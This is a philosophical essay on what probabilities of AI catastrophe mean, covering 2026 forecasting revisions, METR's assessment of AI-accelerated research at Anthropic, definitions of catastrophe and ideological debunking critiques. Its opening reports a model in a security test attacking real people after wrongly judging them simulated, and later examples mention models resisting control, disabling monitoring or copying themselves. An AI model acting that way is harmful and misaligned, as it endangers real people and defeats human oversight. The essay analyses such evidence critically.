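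Bad test results are harder to discount than good ones, because a model that is careful only when it suspects a test can still pass. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which a model in one of AISI's security tests tried to harm real people outside the test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, because a model that harms people whenever it wrongly concludes that they are simulated is dangerous to real people.

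How much harm a model can do also depends on the organisation that runs it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside four large developers. Organisations have dispositions too, such as whether staff would notice an agent misbehaving and whether managers would then withdraw a profitable product. These dispositions don't depend on what the managers say they would do, but they are harder to discover than facts about a model, because nobody can run a company a thousand times from the same starting point. They can also change when the company hires a new director or runs short of money.

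Some claims about AI risk are therefore true or false much as the claim that a wall contains asbestos is. A dangerous disposition can exist even if all the evidence makes it improbable. But such facts can't be the whole basis for the 5% in the 2023 survey, because the respondents were asked about future AI advances, including systems that nobody had built. The dispositions of today's systems and companies are evidence about those future systems, and someone has to judge how strong that evidence is.

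### November 2026: had the world changed, or the evidence?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly revises its predictions of when AI will reach certain abilities. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

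Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all predicted that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed its development. In August, even the member who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports on revisions that month, including one by the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

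The most important reason for the AI Futures Project's revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Under their most aggressive model in August, the probability of an effect at least this large by November was less than 4%.

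An invented example shows why such a result can justify a large revision. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 8% probability that AI is in a period of fast acceleration, in which case she would expect a result like METR's with a probability of 40%. Otherwise she would expect it with a probability of only 0.5%. When METR reports the result, the probability of fast acceleration should rise to

(0.08 × 0.4) / (0.08 × 0.4 + 0.92 × 0.005) ≈ 0.87.

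She can go from 8% to 87% in a day, although METR's publication did nothing to speed up AI.

Companies trained new models between August and November and used them in their research, so the world did change somewhat. But METR was describing an acceleration that had begun around October 2025, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below a factor of two. Much of what surprised the forecasters in November was therefore probably already true when they published in August. They learned about it later, as astronomers learned more about an asteroid whose orbit had not changed. In August, the evidence at Anthropic supported earlier dates than the public evidence did.

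Mowshowitz argues that AI companies had publicly been saying much the same as METR's report for some time, and that people who made major revisions because of the report must previously have made a mistake. A large revision doesn't prove an earlier mistake, since a forecaster who judged her evidence perfectly can still learn something surprising. He may still be right that the forecasters had given too little weight to the companies' statements. But companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate its progress, so outsiders had some reason to discount what they said.

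A long series of revisions in the same direction can also suggest that forecasters were making a mistake, but it does not prove it. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that this already seemed much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth also rose several times in a row, and this was compatible with good forecasting. The evidence of a mistake is stronger when forecasters could have predicted the direction of their next revision, or when many of them make the same error on different questions, as Todd found.

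All these disagreements are about what the evidence supported at a given time. Mowshowitz's criticism would make no sense if the August figures had only expressed the forecasters' confidence, because the forecasters presumably reported their confidence correctly. Nor would it make sense to accuse them of misjudging an objective chance that nobody could know. Lifland and colleagues made a similar assumption when they considered possible reasons why their model had been wrong.

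### Could Anthropic be wrong about its own speed?

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

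METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's complaint that the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated assumes that there was an actual rate of progress that the report could get wrong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to assume this too. According to Brinsa, he responded that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was difficult to put an exact figure on the effect.

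It is difficult to say how fast AI is improving, partly because the answer depends on the measure used, as it did for the danger of coal mining. One index that combines many tests of AI ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, the result could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. That differs from the speed of AI progress, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

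Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". One reason is that testers have few tasks that take a human expert days. For the model with the 12-hour result, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This uncertainty makes it easy to misjudge the pace of progress, but there is still a real pace that an estimate can get right or wrong. For example, a claim that Anthropic was improving its models at a tenth of its former speed would be false on every measure METR considered.

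Anthropic's threshold mixes a fact about the world with a fact about the company's beliefs. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. She thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. That expectation is a fact about Anthropic, though whether it is justified depends on the evidence.

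Outsiders can't fully check that evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative before the assessment was published, to avoid helping competitors, and METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. What the public knows, what METR saw and what Anthropic has may therefore each support a different probability. Nobody has the total evidence, which also includes whatever other companies know about their own models. So every forecaster could be wrong about what the total evidence supports, even if they all reason perfectly from the evidence they have.

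### If an estimate is only a state of mind

Perhaps there is no fact about what the evidence supports, and a figure like 5% only measures how confident somebody is. The tournament seems to support Ramsey's objection to Keynes, because two groups of intelligent people shared their arguments for months and one group's median was still about eight times the other's.

If this view is correct, Yampolskiy and LeCun contradict each other no more than two people do when one feels cold and the other feels warm. Each could still be inconsistent, for example by giving a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in any way. But neither could learn that he had given an argument too much weight or a test result too little, because there would be no correct weight.

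The size of the disagreement alone doesn't establish this. Astronomers also disagreed by a factor of about ten over 2024 YR4, but they could test their assumptions on other asteroids. AI forecasters can test some of theirs by comparing earlier predictions with what happened. The tests so far suggest that many people underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they provide much less evidence about whether powerful AI would be misaligned. We should therefore expect the evidence to support a wide range of probabilities.

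Even a wide range of estimates excludes some figures. On Cappelen and colleagues' list, AI destroys humanity only if all four ways of surviving fail. If each has a 50% probability of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An estimate of 99% requires an average probability of failure of about 99.7% at each step. An estimate of one in a million requires about 97% confidence in each way of surviving, even after learning that the previous ones had failed, or near certainty about one of them.

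Such confidence seems hard to justify. If AI has become extremely powerful and nobody has managed to ban it, that is some reason to doubt that people will control it. We should also allow for mistakes in any argument for an extreme probability, as with the proofs that a bomb could not ignite the air. These points don't settle whether 1% or 20% is the better estimate, but they suggest that 99% and "effectively zero" both go beyond the evidence. An estimate could not go beyond the evidence if it only described the person who made it.

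However, the estimate is only as reliable as the list of steps behind it. Someone could divide the same future into ten steps, give each a moderate probability, and get a much smaller number. With so many steps, it is easy to forget that they may fail together.

Claims about what a model would do, or how fast a company is improving its models, can be true or false regardless of anyone's confidence or evidence. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe can be better or worse supported by evidence, even if there is no objective chance for it to match. A survey median is evidence of what the respondents believe, but it is evidence of the probability only to the extent that they have judged their evidence well.

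### Which outcomes count as a catastrophe, and for whom

The definition of a catastrophe can change an estimate more than new evidence does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives estimates for human extinction and for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The experts' median for AI was 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' was 0.38% and about 2%. Neither set of figures is a better estimate of "the risk from AI", because whoever uses that phrase still has to decide how many deaths it requires.

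The 2023 survey added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction, and disempowerment is harder to judge. Suppose AI systems gradually take over the work of governments. People live longer and more comfortably than before, but they can no longer take back control. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good human life may call this a catastrophe, while someone who cares only about people's health and happiness may welcome it. If they both give this future a 30% probability and extinction a 1% probability, one will report a 31% risk of catastrophe and the other 1%, even though they agree about what AI is likely to do.

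On the relational account of risk, we also have to say who or what is at risk. An AI system that makes one government unbeatable could be a catastrophe for that government's opponents and a triumph for its supporters. Extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, but people disagree about whether it would also be bad that later generations were never born. Their view on this affects how much effort they think a 1% probability of extinction justifies, but not whether the evidence supports that figure.

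Once a survey has specified an outcome, whether it happens doesn't depend on how anyone values it. Two engineers may disagree about whether permanent rule by AI would be a disaster, but a model that would disable its monitoring software on one engineer's computer would also do so on the other's.

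## The ideological critique of AI risk: what debunking can reach

Some critics of AI risk study the people who warn about it. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do almost any intellectual task. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people, Extropians and cosmists hope minds very unlike ours will spread through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

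According to Torres, the field of AI safety grew out of the same movements. Gebru and Torres make a historical claim about where the race came from and a moral claim about the harm it does. Neither claim implies that AI can't cause a catastrophe or that fear of one is only an ideology.

### The history and the harm

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL movements in the second wave of eugenics. In the first wave, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer ways of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that the other movements are closely connected to it and share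 the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ. The biologist Julian Huxley, for instance, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. Two of DeepMind's founders had a long history in the movement, and Torres says they started the company, now part of Google, because they expected superhuman AI to bring either utopia or destruction. Torres thinks we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI without these ideologies.

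Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that leaders should be elected, even though Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research because he expects it to kill us and Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. But Brennan objects that Torres often treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, although an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the thesis highly polemical and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. The worry is also older than most of the ideologies Torres groups together, since Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually.

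The evidence that these ideas influenced the founders of AI companies seems good, but it is much weaker for the thousands of researchers who answered the 2023 survey on AI and extinction.

Gebru and Torres state their moral claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They argue that the movement to build AGI produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that it uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres gives the example of an OpenAI contractor that paid Kenyans as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

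Brennan replies that the movements' most alarming ideas are thought experiments of a kind common in analytic philosophy, and that Torres has found little evidence of members acting on them. Large effective altruist funders, for example, support charities for people alive today as well as for future generations. This is a fair answer to the charge of fanaticism, but it is irrelevant to the question of the Kenyan workers' pay.

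The moral claim could be true whether or not AI causes a catastrophe. Underpaying people for traumatic work would be wrong even if AGI were impossible, and no less wrong if AGI were about to kill us. Someone can also hold both concerns. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains that the organisation concentrates on present harms and thinks AGI gets too much attention, but takes long-term risks seriously.

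### Do Gebru and Torres deny the risk?

In the abstract of their joint paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they write that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". An engineer can check a program that diagnoses one disease against known cases, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. If the paper is right, the lack of adequate tests is a reason to think AGI would be dangerous, and the paper doesn't claim that AGI would be harmless.

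Torres has written more about extinction than Gebru has, and has changed their mind about the risk from AI. In *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, Torres (2019) warned that if we failed to control the first AGI, the default outcome "could be total human annihilation". Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, reports on an article in which Torres imagined an AI system that tries to bring about world peace by launching every nuclear weapon. Programmers could forbid that plan, Torres wrote, "But what about its Plan B?" But in the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres says there is "no plausible account of how an AGI could realistically accomplish" our extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) is still "quite skeptical" of "AI doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone.

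In the Truthdig article, Torres makes an argument unrelated to eugenics. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of mosquito-like robots that appear everywhere at once, and Yudkowsky's of tiny artificial bacteria that kill everybody at the same moment, and finds no evidence for either. Defenders can reply that an AI far cleverer than us would find methods we can't imagine. Torres answers that this amounts to believing in magic, and that a magical AI might just as well leave us alone.

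Torres is right that our failure to imagine a method isn't evidence that one exists, but we can sometimes predict a result without knowing how it will come about. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster should expect to lose, though she can't say which moves will beat her. The comparison works only if AI systems would be far better than us at the relevant tasks and would oppose us, and we need evidence about AI to decide whether both are true. Torres also sets a very demanding standard by asking how AI could kill every human being. Killing a tenth of humanity would be much easier, and most people would call that a catastrophe too.

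Some people argue that even a tiny probability of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. Torres replies that by this reasoning you should never sneeze again if someone warns you that your next sneeze will blow up the universe. Brennan points out that people who devote their careers to AI risk generally don't think the probability is tiny, and the medians of 5% and 10% in the 2023 survey suggest that many other researchers don't either. So Torres's objection is good, but it applies to few of the people who are worried about AI risk.

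In the 2025 article, Torres also dismisses *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as mostly science fiction, and notes that each extra detail makes a story less probable. If ten details each have an 80% probability given the earlier ones, the probability that all ten are true is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). This is a good reason not to expect that particular story to come true. But a catastrophe could happen in many ways, so the probability of some catastrophe is higher than the probability of any single scenario.

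*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares each step in the argument for catastrophe with what happened between 2023 and 2025. The steps are that AI improves itself very rapidly, becomes superintelligent, and has goals that lead it to kill us. This kind of criticism bears directly on the risk, so new evidence can strengthen or weaken its case. For example, METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models came almost a year after the article.

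Other recent critics have returned to the movements themselves. In RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls TESCREAL effectively a secular religion and regards the dispute between doomers and people who want to speed up AI as a family quarrel. In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) likens the competition between AI companies to a feud between sects. These comparisons may help to explain why some AI researchers are so fervent, but a sect that expects the world to end can still be right about a specific danger.

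Torres's newest claims may be reasons to worry more. In pieces for Truthdig, Torres (2025) accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about safety, and describes powerful people in Silicon Valley who regard humanity as a transitional species. An article on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society reports that Torres attributes "human extinctionist preferences" to many of the industry's leaders and says they want digital beings to replace biological humans. If that is true, the people who build AI have less reason to make sure we survive it.

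### The Napoleon pills

We need a debunking argument to get from the history of a belief to a conclusion about whether we should hold it. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with two pills in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), and the blog post *On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* (2009) also discusses the example. One pill makes you believe that Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo, and the other that he lost it. Joyce thinks that if you discover beyond doubt that your belief about the battle comes from one of these pills, this should undermine your faith in the belief, whichever pill it was.

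Napoleon lost, so someone who took the second pill has a true belief. Learning about the pill doesn't show that the belief is false, but it takes away her reason for holding it. She is in the same position as someone who has never heard how the battle ended. If she reads a history book, she can return to her old belief with good reason.

Guy Kahane sets out the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). One premise is that a certain cause explains why someone holds a belief. The other is that this cause doesn't track the truth, which roughly means that it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Applied to AI, the argument would be:

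1. The TESCREAL ideologies explain why people believe that AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. These ideologies would lead people to believe this whether or not it was true.
3. So people are not justified in believing it.

Someone who went further and concluded that AI will not cause a catastrophe would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim's truth by its origin. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, partly through his research on heredity. Epidemiologists use these methods to find out whether chemicals cause cancer, and their results are no less reliable because Galton was a eugenicist. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala ask whether debunking arguments against religion necessarily commit this fallacy, since such arguments seem to confuse the origin of a belief with its justification. The three-step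 argument about AI avoids the fallacy because its conclusion is only about justification.

But both of its premises need evidence. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected AI researchers, has decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her evidence is that he wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom prominently. This suggests that Bostrom influenced him, but it doesn't show whether an ideology or an argument persuaded him.

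### How much do causes matter?

Philosophers disagree about how much we should care about the causes of our beliefs. In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White doubts that learning what caused a belief has any special power to undermine it. A belief isn't undermined just because we would have held it even if it were false. If you posted a letter two weeks ago, you can reasonably believe that it has arrived, even though you would still believe this if the post office had lost it. White suggests that when such challenges are powerful, the reason is often something else, such as the discovery that equally thoughtful people disagree with us.

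The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject. It troubled him that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that someone in this position should lose confidence only to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question. Someone who learns that a pill gave her a belief about Napoleon has such a reason, because pills are a very unreliable source of history. It is less clear that Cohen had one, since Oxford might have taught him the better view.

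Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, discusses the argument that we hold our moral beliefs only because we evolved to, and so aren't justified in holding them. We may be unable to show that evolution made our moral judgment reliable without relying on that judgment, but we also can't show that our senses are reliable without using them. If every belief needed an independent guarantee, hardly any would be justified. A debunker therefore needs positive evidence that a way of forming beliefs tends to produce false ones.

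A critic of AI safety would have to show that these movements tend to be wrong about AI. Their record is mixed. DeepMind's founders were right that AI would become enormously important, when few people in business thought so. This is some evidence that their community could judge how fast AI would progress, though the founders also helped cause that progress. It is much weaker evidence that the community can judge whether AI will kill us.

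Critics face another difficulty, which *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology* (Sinclair 2018) describes for morality. Joyce argues that nobody has a believable account of how moral facts could cause our moral judgments. Sinclair replies that whether such an account is believable depends on what we may assume about moral truth. A debunker has to show that the assumptions that would support such an account are unreasonable, without making her own debunking argument unnecessary.

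Danger from AI could cause warnings in an obvious way, because models behave badly in tests and researchers notice and report it. A critic can object that such tests reveal nothing about real danger, but if she can show this, she has a direct argument against the warnings and no longer needs the history of eugenics.

Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) suggests that we can use the history of ideas to ask what effects a way of thinking has and whose interests it serves, as well as whether a belief is justified. Gebru and Torres's work is probably most valuable when we read it this way. A company that describes its product as a step towards a machine that will save or destroy humanity may find it easier to attract money and talent, and journalists may ask fewer questions about the people who label its data. These effects would be a good reason to talk about AI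 differently, even if the company were right about the danger.

### What if the warnings would have come anyway?

An invented example shows how much a debunking argument should change someone's mind. Suppose a woman wonders whether the risk from AI is high, by which she means that very powerful systems built with present methods would probably escape human control. Her credence is 5%, which means odds of 1 to 19. She then hears that many AI researchers have issued warnings, and thinks this is four times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. She also reads about experiments in which models resisted control, and thinks these results are three times as likely if the risk is high. If the experiments are independent of the warnings, she should multiply her odds by both numbers:

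1/19 × 4 × 3 = 12/19.

Odds of 12 to 19 correspond to a credence of 12/31, or about 39%.

Now a historian convinces her that the researchers belong to an ideological movement and would have issued the same warnings even if the risk had been low. The warnings are then equally likely whether the risk is high or low, so she should multiply her odds by 1 instead of 4. Her credence falls to 3/22, or about 14%. Without the experiments, it would fall back to 5%.

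| Evidence she relies on | Odds that the risk is high | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warnings nor experiments | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Experiments only | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Warnings only | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Warnings and experiments | 12 to 19 | 39% |

The historian has returned her credence to what it would have been if she had never heard the warnings. This can't reduce it to zero, because she wasn't certain that the risk was low before she heard them.

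To lower it further, the historian would have to show that the researchers are more likely to issue warnings when the risk is low. Jong and Visala consider causes like this, which systematically lead people towards falsehoods. If the warnings were half as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, her credence would be about 7% even after the experiments. But it is hard to see why an ideology would make people worry more about AI when it is safer.

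More often, an ideology only partly explains the warnings. Suppose its members would have issued them with a probability of 60% if the risk were low and 95% if it were high. The warnings are then about 1.6 times as likely if the risk is high, and her credence should be 20%. Her credence therefore depends on how strong the ideological influence is, and we can't work that out by tracing how the movements are related.

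The historian might also ask where the 5% came from. If the woman took it from the 2023 survey, it already includes researchers' opinions, and she has counted some of them twice. She should then look for a starting point that doesn't depend on them. If she starts at 1%, the experiments raise it to about 3%. She shouldn't start at zero, because that would mean she was certain the risk is low, and she has no evidence for that either. No experiment could then change her mind, since zero multiplied by any number is zero.

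The experiments may not be independent of the ideology. Suppose a certain kind of experiment has a 30% chance of an alarming result if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. An alarming result from one experiment is then three times as likely if the risk is high. But if researchers who expect danger run ten experiments and tell us only that there was an alarming result, we learn much less. The probability of at least one alarming result is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 if the risk is high and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 if it is low, so the report is only about 1.5 times as likely if the risk is high. On that evidence alone, her credence should rise from 5% to about 7% instead of 14%. The remedy is to find out how many experiments they ran and ask somebody else to repeat them.

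Ideology may also have caused both the hazard and the warnings. A club of fireworks enthusiasts might build a factory in a town and then warn the neighbours that it could explode. Without the club, there would have been neither warnings nor a factory. If Torres is right that nobody would be talking about AGI without the TESCREAL movements, then without them companies would probably not be trying to build it, and the supposed danger would be much smaller. We therefore can't discount the warnings just because they wouldn't exist without the ideology. We have to ask whether the movements' members would have issued them even if the systems they were building had been safe.

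### What remains of an AI estimate

Someone who gives a probability of an AI catastrophe may be describing a chance or disposition in the world, her own confidence, or what the evidence supports. In each case, she has to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

A debunking argument doesn't affect chances or dispositions. If a model would copy itself to another computer in one run out of a thousand, it would do so whatever critics say about the people who first worried about this. The same is true of any objective chance that humanity will lose control of AI. Similarly, explaining why people believed in polywater could not have changed what was in the tubes. The ideology may have helped create dangerous dispositions in AI, for example by making developers hurry, but in that case it helps explain the danger.

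Credences are easier to debunk. Suppose two students both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Maya adopted the figure because everybody in her effective altruism group seemed to believe something similar. Leo arrived at it after reading several experiments and the objections to them. If Maya learns that her friends would have said the same whatever the evidence showed, and she has no other evidence, she has no more reason to believe 20% than someone who took a pill that caused the belief. Leo may have read the experiments only because an effective altruist recommended them. That explains why he read them, but their results would have been the same if he had found them by accident.

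The test applies to low credences as well. A student who says 0.1% because everyone in her department laughs at AI doomers is in Maya's position. Torres believed in the danger during ten years in the TESCREAL movement and became sceptical after turning against it. Someone could explain each opinion by the company Torres kept. It would be fairer to assess the argument about the missing mechanism, since its strength doesn't depend on who makes it.

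How strongly evidence supports the prediction of a catastrophe doesn't depend on why people believe it. The origin of a warning matters only if the warning itself is part of the evidence. Shullenberger points out that Yudkowsky never went to college and has no formal technical training. That is relevant if we are asked to trust his forecasts, but not if he gives an argument whose steps we can check. Similarly, a mathematician's reputation is a reason to believe an unpublished result, but it becomes almost irrelevant once other mathematicians have worked through the proof.

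Outsiders often have to rely on testimony about AI, as the public did when Anthropic withheld much of what METR had seen. They can then reasonably ask about the beliefs and motives of the people testifying. Debunking arguments will matter less if companies publish more of their data.

The history of a movement can also show that its members' warnings aren't independent. Suppose two researchers each issue a warning that is four times as likely if the risk is high as if it isn't. If they reached their conclusions separately, the woman who started at 5% should multiply her odds by 4 twice, which gives a credence of about 46%. If one merely repeated what the other had told him, she should multiply by 4 only once, which gives about 17%. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the AI safety community, told Hendrix that it was tight-knit, and that some computer scientists accepted its grants without looking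 into the ideology behind them. A letter with a thousand signatures from such a community may therefore be much weaker evidence than a thousand separate opinions, though it could still be better evidence than one.

The ideological critique applies most strongly to the choice of what counts as a catastrophe. In the Truthdig article, Torres says that "existential risk" means the possibility of human extinction in everyday language, but that Bostrom and others use it for anything that would prevent us from fulfilling our long-term potential in the universe. Bostrom once defined it as anything that would keep us from "technological maturity", when our economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could achieve.

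Suppose governments ban advanced AI forever, and people live in peace and comfort for a million years without ever leaving Earth. This would be a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, though few of those people would think so.

The history of transhumanism helps to explain why anyone would define catastrophe like this, and it is a good reason not to assume that the rest of us would. It doesn't prove that the peaceful million years would be enough. But we can't test a value with an experiment, as we can test a claim about what a model would do. Someone who realises that she learned from her friends to want a universe full of digital people may find no other reason to want it, or she may think it over and still want it.

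Values also affect how much we should sacrifice to prevent extinction. In the 2025 article, Torres defends an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On a "further-loss view", it is also bad because of everything that could have existed afterwards. Longtermists have estimated that there could be at least 10⁵⁸ people in the future, most of them digital. Suppose a policy would reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If we count everyone who might ever live, it saves 10⁵². An argument that debunked the further-loss view would make many drastic policies much harder to justify. But it wouldn't change how much the policy reduces the probability of extinction, and Torres thinks nearly everyone agrees that killing everyone alive today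 would be terrible.

Brennan first says that Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts, since anyone who thought AI might kill us within 30 years would worry about it. Later in the same essay, Brennan says the disagreement is entirely about what utopia should look like. These claims conflict, but each is partly right, because Torres and the longtermists disagree both about how likely AI is to kill everyone and about which futures would be worth having. The ideological critique is much more useful for the second disagreement.

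### Commercial motives

Another explanation of why people warn about AI is financial. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that enthusiasm for AI and fear of it both help sustain an image of AI as supremely capable. A company that tells investors its product could destroy the world is also telling them that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

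This can be a good debunking argument against a company's warnings. If the company would issue them for publicity even if its product were harmless, the woman in the example should leave her odds unchanged when she hears them. But she should do the same with its reassurances. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* argues that developers will become harder to restrain as AI becomes more valuable, and that corporations are already good at continuing risky activities. A company that hopes to make billions has a reason to call its product safe whether or not it is. If she discounts the warnings for commercial motives but accepts the reassurances, her credence will fall for no good reason.

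Some warnings go against the speaker's financial interests. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think their work may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He is unlikely to have given up a job at an AI company to advertise its products. His warning is therefore evidence that the fear inside these companies is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because ideology can also produce sincere fear.

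The commercial and ideological explanations don't combine easily, because a chief executive can't both invent the danger of superintelligence to raise money and believe in it on religious faith. Different people may have different motives, and a sincere believer may also want to raise money. But a critic who switches between the explanations whenever it's convenient can dismiss any warning, including a correct one.

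Doctorow also doesn't think that current AI is intelligent, or that the techniques behind it will lead to intelligence. This claim has nothing to do with motives. We can test it by looking at what AI systems do, and its truth wouldn't change if every AI company stopped issuing warnings.
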